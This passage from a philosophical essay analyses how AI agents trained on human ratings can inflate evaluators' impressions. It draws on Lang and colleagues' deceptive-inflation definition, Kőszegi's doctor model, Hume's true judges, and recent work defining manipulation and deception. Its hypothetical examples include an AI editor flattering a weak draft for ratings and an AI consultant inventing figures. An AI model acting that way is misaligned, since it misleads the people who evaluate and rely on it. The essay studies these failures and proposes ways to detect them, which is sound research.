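The two parts can also affect each other through the evaluator's mind. In the formula, errors are always errors about F, but the formula doesn't specify what causes them. A doctor's warm manner is a real benefit to a patient, and it may also lead the patient to overrate the diagnosis. The warmth then counts twice, once correctly as part of the patient's experience and once incorrectly through overconfidence in the diagnosis.

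A more serious objection is that the definition measures errors in value rather than false beliefs. If the client cares mostly about the pleasure of reading and w is 0.9, the client overrates the invented report by only 0.6 but is as wrong about the figures as before. The invented report is now actually the better one, at 8.3 against 8. Similarly, a comedian who moves an audience with a made-up story about a childhood illness has inflated nothing if the audience came only for the experience, even though they go home believing it.

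Lang and colleagues borrow a broader idea of deception from other researchers, who define it as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. The comedian fits that definition. A defender of the view can say that lying and inflating one's performance are different faults, and that the formula covers only inflation. That seems right, but an agent could then avoid deceptive inflation entirely and still tell many lies.

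### When pleasure depends on what people believe

In the consultant example, the client would enjoy the layout just as much if they knew the figures were wrong. But many pleasures depend on beliefs about quality. For example, a homeowner who has paid for a renovation takes pride in it partly because they think the work is good.

Suppose, in an example that again isn't from the paper, that the homeowner's return is the quality of the work plus k times the quality they believe it has. The number k says how much the pride matters. A builder can do careful work of quality 6, which looks like quality 6. Or the builder can do shoddy work of quality 3 and polish it until it looks like quality 9. The true returns are

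- careful work: 6 + 6k
- polished shoddy work: 3 + 9k.

Careful work is better only if 6 + 6k is more than 3 + 9k, that is, if k is below 1. When k is 0.5, careful work scores 9 and shoddy work scores 7.5, but when k is 2, shoddy work scores 21 and careful work scores 18.

The homeowner infers a return of 6 + 6k from the careful work and 9 + 9k from the shoddy work, so the shoddy work always gets the better rating. The actual return from the shoddy work is 3 + 9k, so its overestimation error is 6 for any k, which is the difference between the believed quality of 9 and the actual quality of 3. The pride technically counts as an experience, because the homeowner's belief depends only on what they observed, so it cancels out of the error as the pleasure of a nice layout did.

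If k is below 1, the definition works as it should. The reference policy is careful work, and the shoddy work has a higher overestimation error and a higher rating, so it counts as deceptive inflation. If k is above 1, the shoddy work is the true optimum and therefore becomes the reference policy. A policy can't have a higher overestimation error than itself, so the shoddy work no longer counts as deceptive inflation, even though the homeowner is as wrong about the walls as before.

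One could repair this by changing the reference policy. The definition allows any reference, and Lang and colleagues use the true optimum for their theorem. If the reference is always careful work, the shoddy work counts as deceptive inflation for every k. But when k is above 1, the shoddy work is also the policy that gives the homeowner the highest return. Anyone who insists on careful work as the reference has already decided that deceiving the homeowner is bad for a reason the return leaves out.

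Lang and colleagues give an example in which the best policy misleads the evaluator. An agent can aim for one of four results, a, b, c and d, ordered from best to worst. The evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d. Aiming for a usually produces d, so b is the optimal choice. The evaluator sees only that the result is either a or b and assigns it a value between the two, so b looks better than it is. In variations on the example, the policy that RLHF selects is suboptimal but better than it looks, suboptimal and worse than it looks, or optimal and better than it looks. They conclude that being misleading and being suboptimal are in principle independent.

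The homeowner's case goes further than the four-result example. In that example, b would still be the best choice if the evaluator could see everything, and the overrating is a side effect. If the homeowner could see everything, careful work would be the better choice, worth 6 + 6k against 3 + 3k for the shoddy work. When k is above 1, the shoddy work is the best choice only because the homeowner has a false belief about it.

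### Audiences who know what the agent is trying to do

A defender of the view can reply that people don't keep believing whatever they are shown. If builders regularly give shoddy work a polished finish, homeowners will learn not to judge the work by its finish.

Lang and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If the evaluator knows exactly which policy the agent follows, knows how the environment works and updates rationally, then J_obs equals J for every policy. Even an evaluator who saw nothing could give the right rating on average by working out what the policy usually achieves. Likewise, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that when an AI assistant interferes with what a person sees, a person who knows the assistant's policy is less certain about the world but can still form well-calibrated beliefs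 about it.

In the renovation example, this means that the believed quality of a builder's work equals its actual quality on average, just as a rational reader's suspicion of the butler can't rise on average. People who know that a builder always does shoddy work will believe its quality is 3 even when the surfaces gleam. The average return from any policy is then (1 + k) times the average quality, so careful work has the highest average return for every non-negative k.

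A homeowner like this can still overrate a particular job, as long as they underrate others by the same total amount. But no policy meets the definition relative to the true optimum any longer, because a policy with a higher J_obs than the optimum would also need a higher J, which is impossible.

This reply depends on what the audience expects, which creates a problem for a well-meaning builder. Suppose that k is 2 and homeowners expect careful work. On any single job, the builder can then make the homeowner better off by doing shoddy work and polishing it. If builders do this, homeowners will find out and stop trusting them.

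### A doctor who cares about a patient's hopes

In *Emotional Agency*, the economist Kőszegi (2006) models this temptation. The main example is a doctor with no selfish motives. The doctor learns a patient's prognosis, a number s between 0 and 1, and recommends one of two treatments. Aggressive treatment is medically better if s is above a threshold, and palliative care if s is below it. The patient's later health is worth s with the right treatment and less with the wrong one.

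The patient's utility is a weighted sum of the health they end up with, which has weight 1 − w, and the hope or dread they feel beforehand, which has weight w. The hope or dread equals the health they expect given their beliefs. The doctor wants to maximise exactly this sum.

The doctor can't prove the prognosis, so the patient learns only which treatment the doctor recommends. Kind words add no information, because the doctor would choose the kindest ones whatever the prognosis.

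The best plan, judged in advance, is to recommend whichever treatment is medically better. The patient knows how the doctor behaves, so their average hope equals their average health, and the same plan maximizes both.

But the doctor doesn't make the decision in advance. Suppose the prognosis is slightly below the threshold. Palliative care is then very slightly better medically, but the patient would learn from that recommendation that their chances are poor. The doctor recommends aggressive treatment instead, because that recommendation gives the patient a good deal of hope.

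The patient expects this, so either recommendation gives less hope than it would from a doctor who always gave the medically correct advice. A recommendation of aggressive treatment is less encouraging because some of the people who receive it are very ill, and a recommendation of palliative care is more frightening because now only the sickest receive it. The doctor still can't do better by being honest in a particular case, since the patient will discount the advice anyway.

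For a numerical example, which isn't Kőszegi's, let every prognosis from 0 to 1 be equally likely, put the threshold at 0.5, and let the wrong treatment cost twice the distance between the prognosis and the threshold. Let hope and health count equally. Kőszegi's condition then implies that the doctor recommends aggressive treatment for every prognosis above about 0.28. The averages are:

| | Health | Hope | Total utility |
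|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor is committed to medically correct advice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The doctor is free to choose, and the patient understands this | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| The doctor is free to choose, and the patient takes advice at face value | 0.438 | 0.625 | 0.531 |

The doctor's kindness leaves the patient in the second row worse off in both respects than the patient in the first. Kőszegi proves that, even in the best equilibrium, the patient's utility falls as w rises, and at some point the advice may carry no information at all. People who care more about their feelings get worse advice and feel worse on average. They are still at least as well off as if they had the same treatment whatever the prognosis, because otherwise they would ignore the doctor.

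The doctor's advice is nearly always correct if the wrong treatment would be extremely harmful. The doctor also has no reason to distort a recommendation that doesn't indicate the patient's prognosis. A patient's ignorance can help for the same reason. Kőszegi gives the example of a doctor who finds it harder to send a patient to hospital because the patient has been told that only people with really bad results go there.

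If the doctor can prove a test result by showing it, and the patient knows the doctor has it, the doctor reveals it whether it is good or bad, because the patient would take silence to mean the worst possible news. But if the patient can't be sure the result has arrived, the doctor can pretend not to have it. The doctor then shares good news and withholds bad news, except perhaps when the news is so bad that the patient would make a serious mistake without it.

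Kőszegi suggests that professional norms and guidelines may partly serve to commit advisers to undistorted advice. This is hard to do well, because people consult experts for judgement in situations that nobody can describe in advance. A cruder commitment is to say the same thing almost regardless of the facts. Kőszegi thinks this is partly why the US Department of Homeland Security kept its terrorism warnings at a high level for so long. An informative warning would have frightened people so much that officials would have issued it too rarely.

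Even a committed adviser shouldn't always tell the whole truth. Kőszegi's result that honest advice is best in advance depends on the assumption that hope rises in direct proportion to expected health. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) allows beliefs to affect wellbeing in other ways. If a person finds information distressing in itself but needs it to make decisions, the adviser can do no better than to recommend an action and say nothing else. If a person suffers whenever their beliefs change, the best policy is to tell them everything or nothing. In the paper's example of a doctor and patient, the doctor sometimes recommends drastic action to healthy people.

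These policies withhold information, but they can't make a rational listener too optimistic on average. So they don't rescue the shoddy builder.

### Listeners who take things at face value

The reply from knowing audiences fails in the third row of the doctor table, where the patient assumes that the doctor always gives the medically correct advice. The doctor distorts the advice even more than before, recommending aggressive treatment for every prognosis above 0.25, and the patient's health is the worst in the table. But the patient doesn't discount the advice, so they have a great deal of unjustified hope and the highest total utility. Kőszegi shows that, in general, distorted advice is the best policy for a naive listener even when judged in advance, and that a commitment to honesty is never valuable for such a listener.

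Vague but true statements can mislead some listeners. *Spin Doctors*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, reports a laboratory experiment in which senders described their own type to receivers. Senders could be as vague as they liked, as long as the range they gave included the truth. They chose ranges that ruled out anything worse than the truth but left room for something better, and this systematically misled some receivers.

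A person can be in this position without being foolish. A homeowner who renovates once has no chance to learn how far to trust a particular builder's polish. Emmons and colleagues define a naive observer as someone who acts as if nobody had interfered with what they see, such as a person who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer and concludes that the temperature is 37 degrees. Most people read most thermometers this way, and questioning every reading would keep them from getting much done.

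Evaluators in RLHF would find it hard to do better. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can keep their beliefs calibrated as an assistant's policy changes if they know the initial policy and the rule for updating it. A labeller who has learned how much to trust last month's model doesn't know these things about this month's. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the evaluator knows the policy, and their J_obs holds the evaluator's belief fixed while training searches for the policy that scores best against that belief. This puts the agent in the position of the doctor with the naive patient.

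Distorted advice gives that patient the highest total utility, so it is the true optimum and becomes the reference policy. It therefore doesn't count as deceptive inflation under the definition, even though the patient's hopes exceed their actual health by about 0.19 on average.

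## The view that the goal is the impression an informed evaluator would have

The doctor's false reassurance is the best policy only because the patient's hopes count in full, even when they are mistaken. A third view instead counts the impression the patient would have if informed. A patient who knew the prognosis would hope for exactly the health they could expect. Recalculating the doctor table with that hope, which Kőszegi does not do, lowers the score of the doctor with the trusting patient from 0.531 to 0.438. The doctor committed to medically correct advice then scores highest, at 0.500.

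The shoddy builder also does worse on this view, however much the homeowner's pride matters. An informed homeowner would take pride only in the quality the work actually has, so careful work is worth 6 + 6k and shoddy work 3 + 3k.

On this view, an agent can inflate the experience part of a goal as well as the factual part. Suppose a tester gives a website 9 out of 10 for pleasure but would give it 4 after using it properly. If the tester mistakes the first impression for the informed one, the overestimation error is 5 points, even though the goal consists only of experience. This extends Lang and colleagues' definition, since they don't discuss informed impressions.

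### Properties that depend on responses

A property is *response-dependent* if having it is a matter of how people would respond. Colour is the standard example, since something is red if it would look red to people with normal sight in normal light. A pink lamp over a butcher's counter makes the meat look redder, but it doesn't make the meat redder, because the meat would look the same in daylight. So even if redness consists only in how things look to people, a thing can look redder than it is.

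"Funny", "beautiful" and "well written" can work in the same way. A joke is funny if it would amuse listeners who understand the references, are paying attention and aren't laughing just because everyone else is. A building is beautiful if it would please people who look at it properly, and a paragraph is well written if careful readers would find it clear and pleasant to read. An actual audience may laugh more or less than those informed listeners would. For example, a good joke can get no laughs in a cold, half-empty room.

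The philosopher David Enoch argues that people who hold such views have no good explanation of why some conditions should count for more than others. We charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to charge the battery. Likewise, if people's responses make a joke funny, it is unclear why anyone should improve those responses first.

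Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that better conditions give people a more accurate idea of what they are responding to. A careful tester who wants to find out which ice cream someone likes best has them cleanse their palate between flavours, keeps them equally hungry and varies the order. The tester doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Someone who wants a thing but has a false impression of it wants what they imagine it to be, and may not want the actual thing.

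This seems a good answer, but it justifies only some improvements to the evaluator. It gives a reason to get the toothpaste off the taster's tongue, but no obvious reason to replace the taster with someone with a finer palate.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume, who wanted judges with finer taste, begins *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) with a position much like the view that a good impression is simply success. On this position, a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so every feeling about a poem is right. Hume replies that nobody believes this when two works differ greatly in quality. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

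Hume accepts that beauty is a feeling in the mind, but thinks that certain qualities in objects naturally produce it in people who are in a fit state to respond. A man with a fever doesn't insist on his opinion of flavours. The standard of taste is therefore the joint verdict of true judges, who have five marks:

- *Good sense* lets them see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.
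- *Delicacy* lets them notice small ingredients in a mixture.
- *Practice* in the particular art makes their feelings more exact. They also look at each work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and confused.
- *Comparison* protects them from admiring crude work merely because they have seen nothing better.
- *Freedom from prejudice* means that they set aside friendship or enmity with the author and take up the standpoint of the intended audience.

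Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key also helps with an obvious worry. If good judges are the people who like good work, and good work is what good judges like, the account goes in a circle. Hume answers that whether a person has good sense, delicacy and the rest is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. There is another check in the works that have lasted. Homer pleased Athens and Rome and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day, whereas a bad poet's vogue passes. (Survival is imperfect evidence, since schools and publishers have a hand in it.)

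### Lewis's imagination and Railton's adviser

Later philosophers applied the same pattern to value in general, with ordinary people in place of critics. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker may want a cigarette without valuing it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. As Sobel points out, this requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

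Lewis called the theory "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). The theory doesn't imply that people are always right about what is valuable, because they may not have properly imagined the thing they are judging. But Lewis admits that it comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been different.

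That admission matters for an agent that can change its audience. Suppose a comedy feed coarsens its users' sense of humour until they love its worst jokes. The jokes are as bad as before if the standard is the users' original sense of humour, but the feed has improved them if the standard is whatever sense of humour the users end up with. Someone who wants the view to rule out this kind of improvement has to tie the standard to the earlier tastes, and then has to explain why tastes acquired through education should count.

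Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) requires more knowledge than Lewis does and gives it to an idealized version of the person. For a person A, Railton imagines A+, who is A with full information about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination and no errors in reasoning about means and ends. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find themselves in A's position.

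Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that Lonnie will dislike the clear fluids that would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids.

Only what the adviser, A+, wants for A counts, not what A+ wants for themselves. A+ already knows everything and so has no wish to learn more, but may well want A to learn more. An everyday example comes from crazy88, co-author of a LessWrong post on such theories. A person going to the cinema should look up when the film starts, even though a fully informed version of them wouldn't need to.

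Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because of the adviser's opinion, which merely responds to those facts correctly. In practice, a doctor can therefore test for dehydration without working out what a fully informed Lonnie would advise.

### A product page that palls

An online shop's product page might open with an elaborate animation that delights people at first sight and irritates them after a week. In invented numbers, the first visit is worth 3 to a visitor, each later visit is worth −1, and every visit to a plain page is worth 0. The animated page is then worth 3 in total to someone who visits once, 0 to someone who visits four times, and −6 to someone who visits ten times, but all three would give it the same rating at first sight.

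Hume describes a beauty that is "florid and superficial", pleases at first and soon palls. His true judge would look at the page several times, and the outcome would be the judge's settled impression, which is poor. But Hume also requires the judge to consider what the work is for and adopt the standpoint of its audience. If nearly everyone visits the page once, to buy a kettle, it seems irrelevant that the page would be tiresome by the tenth visit. Hume doesn't say which requirement should take priority here.

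On Lewis's account, the outcome is how people would respond to an accurate idea of the whole run of visits, rather than their first or last impression. They would need to have both the delight and the irritation vividly in mind.

Railton's account gives different answers for different visitors. The adviser of someone who buys one kettle may well favour the animation, while the adviser of someone who reorders printer ink every week would favour the plain page. The adviser would also consider things outside either impression, such as whether the page's charm led the visitor to spend more than they could afford.

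A high rating at first sight can be accurate for some people, but a system trained on first-sight ratings can't identify those people.

### Why care what better judges enjoy?

Jerrold Levinson, a philosopher of art, thinks the real problem with Hume's standard is explaining why people who aren't ideal critics should care what ideal critics prefer. Someone who enjoys a catchy song may accept that ideal critics prefer a string quartet and still see no reason to listen to one.

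Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, the works that have pleased people across many periods and cultures. Critics who can fully appreciate these works are a good guide to which others would reward us most if we learned to appreciate them. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows Levinson in treating the standard as a tool for predicting which works will please us. Hume had similarly noticed that many people with only a faint sense of beauty can relish a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

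The prediction is useful to people who are willing and able to learn, but of little use to the kettle buyer, who isn't going to study web design. Levinson also raised a problem for people who try to become ideal critics, though *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that his solutions fail and that the problem may not be genuine.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the objection also applies to Railton's version, even though the adviser is the person's own better-informed self. As Norlin explains the argument, an adviser who fully grasps how friends feel when somebody keeps pointing out their faults must be able to empathise with them. But the person receiving the advice may lack empathy and be unmoved by the advice, much as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to.

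In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. On this view, a tactless person who would like to be kinder already has some reason to listen to their informed self. A tactless person with no such wish is still a problem for the theory, but when the task is a joke or a web page, users usually differ much less from their informed selves.

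### Whether one adviser can compare everything

Sobel and Rosati also doubt that the ideal adviser makes sense. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the approach is unworkable because a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as its owner would. For example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

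crazy88 and their co-author set out Sobel's objections to the idea that the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. The person who remembers everything may respond to a life quite differently from the person who lived it. The process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser who has known perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person is better off dead. And because a person's outlook changes with age, there would be many advisers, who might disagree.

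In a related second argument, Rosati contrasts choosing peach ice cream over licorice, which leaves a person's tastes as they were, with choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, which means choosing which sensibilities to have. She argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that no independent personality would be left to prefer either.

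Norlin replies that Rosati finds vexing problems in the idea without showing that such an adviser is impossible. The arguments also apply only if the adviser must know everything, and a person who knows all they can know could still serve as a standard. *Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, identifies a premise that the judge must never err. Without that premise, a judge with incomplete information and an imperfect memory is good enough for many comparisons.

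How much this matters depends on what the ideal is for. A theory that defines what is good for people has to give the right answer in every case, but a method for finding out what they value can be roughly right. crazy88 and their co-author use this point to defend Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggest simulating several versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain. A developer who wants better ratings of web pages can also accept rough answers, and has to compare only pages rather than whole lives.

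A small version of Sobel's problem does arise in everyday work. Only a beginner can judge whether an introduction to tax law is clear to beginners, and someone who has read five drafts is no longer a beginner. The practical solution is to give each draft to a fresh group. No reader then sees all five, so the comparison between drafts depends on the groups being similar.

### When qualified judges disagree

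People may respond differently to the same thing even under ideal conditions. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories, which hold that a value is whatever would produce a certain response in us. If our responses differ, it is unclear what these theories should count as a value.

Hume calls some differences in taste blameless and says that no standard can settle them. A reader's favourite may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy, and comedy in particular often fails to please audiences in other countries or periods. Hume's standard applies to differences that come from prejudice, inexperience or a lack of delicacy.

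The natural reply to Egan's problem is to say for whom a work is good. Lewis leaves room for this by making "who are 'we'?" one of the questions a theory of value must answer, and Railton defines what is good person by person. This reply raises few philosophical difficulties, but it causes a problem in training because a reward model gives each output a single number. Suppose that, even after careful reflection, half of all listeners would give one joke 9 and the other half 3, while everyone would give a second joke 7. The averages are 6 and 7, so training favours the second joke, although the first would be better for half the audience.

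It is also hard in practice to tell blameless disagreement from a defect in the judge, and it is tempting to call the people who disagree with us inexperienced.

### Thrillers, surprises and useful ignorance

Some works depend on what the audience doesn't know. A thriller loses its suspense for a reader who knows from the first page who the murderer is, so an informed evaluator may have a worse impression of it than an uninformed one. Knowing in advance would spoil a surprise party even more.

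Railton's account handles this well, because the adviser can know the ending and still want the reader not to know it. The informed self here recommends staying ignorant, whereas in the cinema case it recommends finding something out. Hume gets a similar result by requiring the critic to take up whatever point of view the performance demands, so a critic who has read the last chapter can still judge how the first one would strike somebody who hasn't.

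But this reply brings back the problem with the doctor, because an adviser who can want a reader to stay ignorant for the sake of suspense might also want a dying patient to stay ignorant for the sake of hope. The calculation at the start of this section avoided that problem because it was based on how the patient would feel if they knew, but the same test gives the wrong answer for the thriller.

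One way to separate the cases is to ask people afterwards. Someone who has finished a thriller knows everything the author held back and is usually glad to have learned it late. Some patients would be glad of their false hope, but others would resent the decisions they made because of it. The test therefore gives no single answer about comforting falsehoods, though it does let the person concerned judge.

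### What can stand in for the ideal

Nobody can consult a true judge on demand, let alone a fully informed self, but several ordinary methods capture parts of the ideal.

Expert panels offer practice, comparison and possibly delicacy. Developers can test for delicacy by adding a small flaw to one of two identical texts and seeing which experts notice, much as the key tested Sancho's kinsmen. Since Hume's standard is a joint verdict, it makes sense to collect the experts' opinions separately, before they can influence one another. Panels are weakest where the audience's standpoint matters. An expert on tax law can say whether the introduction is correct but has probably forgotten what it is like not to know the subject, and lay readers may not share an expert's taste.

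Delayed ratings capture the effects of time and repetition. Asking visitors about the product page after a week would reveal irritation that a first-sight rating misses. Their ratings would also reflect some consequences, such as whether the kettle was any good. But training has to wait for these ratings unless somebody simulates the hindsight, and the most annoyed visitors may have left before anyone asks them. Waiting also doesn't help people learn things they have no way to discover, so the client who liked the consultant's invented figures may like them just as much a year later.

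To estimate the impression an informed evaluator would have, developers need ratings made after disclosure. The client rates the report, learns which figures were wrong, and then rates it again. The drop between the two ratings is an estimate of how far the first one exceeded the informed impression. With a thriller, developers should wait until the reader has finished before disclosing what was withheld, and then ask whether the reader is glad to have read it without knowing.

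Disclosing facts to an evaluator can distort the judgment it is meant to measure. Railton sees the same difficulty in the ideal adviser, since giving a person more information may change their psychology as well as correct their beliefs. A client who has just learned that figures were invented may be angry enough to mark down the layout too. Asking about accuracy and layout separately would help a little. Showing other clients the same layout with correct figures would help more, because they would have no invented figures to be angry about when they rated the layout.

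## The view that what matters is how the impression is produced

A comedy club could pay people to sit in the audience and laugh. Laughter is contagious, so the other customers would laugh more, and they would really be amused. Many would still feel cheated if they found out. Television laugh tracks work in much the same way, but viewers know about them and few mind.

People who hold this view judge an agent by how it produces an impression. They think an agent succeeds if it uses fair means and cheats if it uses unfair ones, even when the impressions feel the same.

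Influence isn't unfair in itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that many systems are useful only because they influence people. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has to change what the student believes about maths. People can also consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed, would make the maths program count as manipulative.

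### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues discuss four features that a definition of manipulation might include:

- *Incentive*: influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve some objective.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
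- *Harm*: on one account, the person is worse off than if the system hadn't acted.

Three examples, which aren't from the paper, show that the marks do not always occur together. An AI comedian tells a joke. An AI editor tells a novelist that a weak draft is brilliant. An online shop shows a countdown to the end of an offer, but the countdown restarts whenever the customer reloads the page.

| | Joke | Flattering review | Fake countdown timer |
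|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, laughter | Yes, a high rating from the novelist | Yes, sales |
| Intent | Yes, if the comedian plans its material | Unclear | Yes, if somebody designed it to hurry people |
| Covertness | Low | High | High |
| Harm | Usually none | The novelist doesn't fix the draft | Some customers buy things they don't want |

The joke involves both incentive and intent, so neither can be what makes influence unfair. Incentives still matter in practice, because changing a system's incentives may stop it from learning to manipulate.

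The editor's intent is unclear from the review because it could have produced the same words for two reasons. It may have learned from many generous reviews that praise usually follows a draft, or it may praise the draft because novelists give high ratings to editors who flatter them. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) draws this distinction for false statements. A language model may repeat a common misconception because its training made those words likely, which is different from choosing a falsehood because it will mislead.

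Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving intent out of the definition would make it too broad, since it would cover a system that manipulated someone once by accident while trying out actions. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. In one proposal, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because researchers can't directly observe what it predicts.

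Judging the timer by the harm it causes gives the wrong answer in some cases. A customer who would have bought the same kettle at the same price anyway loses nothing, but the shop has still tried to trick them.

The remaining factor is covertness. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who are aware of an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Jokes are hard to fit into this account, because a comedian hides the punchline and the joke usually fails if the audience sees it coming. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much a person has to know.

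*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) offers a more useful version of this view. It describes manipulation as covertly pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect. A comedian conceals the next line but not the aim of making people laugh. The editor appears to be assessing the draft but is trying to please the novelist, and the paid laughers appear to be ordinary customers.

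Some unfair influence is open, though. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager is doing and why, yet people commonly call nagging manipulation. A customer-service agent that badgers callers for five stars does the same thing. "Coercion" seems too strong a word when the caller can hang up, so a list of unfair means needs to include pressure as well as concealment.

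### Appeals to reason and appeals to feeling

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), also defines manipulation by its process. It contrasts manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, with rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons that the person can examine. On this account, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It does *outcome harm* only if it works and the change is bad for the person.

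They contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. If a shop used a fake timer to sell a few extra kettles, the harm would probably not be significant enough for the ban to apply.

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. So a developer can't tell from the result alone whether the means were fair, and has to inspect the conversation.

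Rational persuasion is a sensible standard for financial advice but a strange one for comedy, because jokes don't make people laugh by rational argument. Other recent definitions have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with honest, rational argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says that manipulation often works covertly or uses emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to avoid scrutiny. A horror film works on its audience's fears and offers no argument, but the audience paid to be frightened.

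Even outside entertainment, plenty of innocent influence is non-rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, and dressing up for a job interview, which tells the interviewer little about how the candidate usually looks. It also describes a moderate position, close to one defended by the philosopher Marcia Baron, that manipulation is presumed wrong but some contexts cancel that presumption. On this view, playing on people's emotions in a drama or misdirecting an opponent in a game isn't wrong at all.

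In a 2025 book, Robert Noggle argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a choice against the person's better judgement. This account distinguishes well between the earlier examples. The novelist wrongly believes the draft is finished and the customer feels unjustified urgency, while someone who laughs at a joke has usually made no mistake. Shlomo Cohen, in another 2025 book, thinks that no definition will cover every case and that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease.

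### Deception in fiction, magic, parties and sales

Of all the unfair means, deception has the most precise definition. In 2023 Ward and colleagues gave one for AI systems, on which an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to have a false belief that the agent doesn't hold itself. The philosopher Thomas Carson had proposed almost the same wording in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008, revised 2015). Written out, x deceives y about a statement p if

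1. x intentionally causes y to believe p,
2. p is false, and
3. x does not believe p.

The third condition doesn't require x to believe that p is false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived her. An AI consultant that invents figures without any view on their accuracy could deceive a client in the same way.

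Deceiving someone also doesn't require x to say anything false. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about recent crashes that really happened. If the friend comes to believe that this flight is especially dangerous, the speaker has deceived them with true statements.

A novel contains many false statements, but the author doesn't intend readers to believe them, so the first condition fails. It can be met if the author passes the novel off as a true story in disguise, and it can also be met within the story. A mystery writer who makes readers suspect the butler when the maid did it has intentionally given them a false belief about the plot. Mystery readers know that writers do this and choose the book partly for that reason.

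A magician who makes spectators believe a coin is in the left hand when it is in the right meets all three conditions. The spectators bought tickets to be fooled about things like coins, but they didn't agree to be fooled about what sort of show it is. A performer who uses the same sleight of hand to convince a widow that her husband is sending messages goes beyond what she consented to.

The guest of honour at a surprise party expects a quiet dinner for two. This is deception too, and the guest can't consent to it in advance without spoiling the surprise. The hosts are guessing that the guest will be pleased afterwards, and they will correct the false belief within hours. If they know that the guest hates surprises, they don't have this excuse.

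Hardly anyone believes a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world, so there is no deception. But customers do believe a shop that says only two kettles are left when the warehouse is full. They expect enthusiasm from a salesperson, but they haven't agreed to false stock figures. Haggling is less clear, because experienced negotiators may not believe "that is the highest I can go."

So the definition covers some harmless acts, and consent has to separate them from the rest. Consent may come from a ticket, from the conventions of a genre, or from a reasonable guess about what the person would say later. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) see minimal risk in deception that participants know about beforehand or that researchers reveal immediately. But they warn that a deceptive game character could win a player's trust and then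 draw out personal details. The player's consent to being fooled about the plot does not extend to this.

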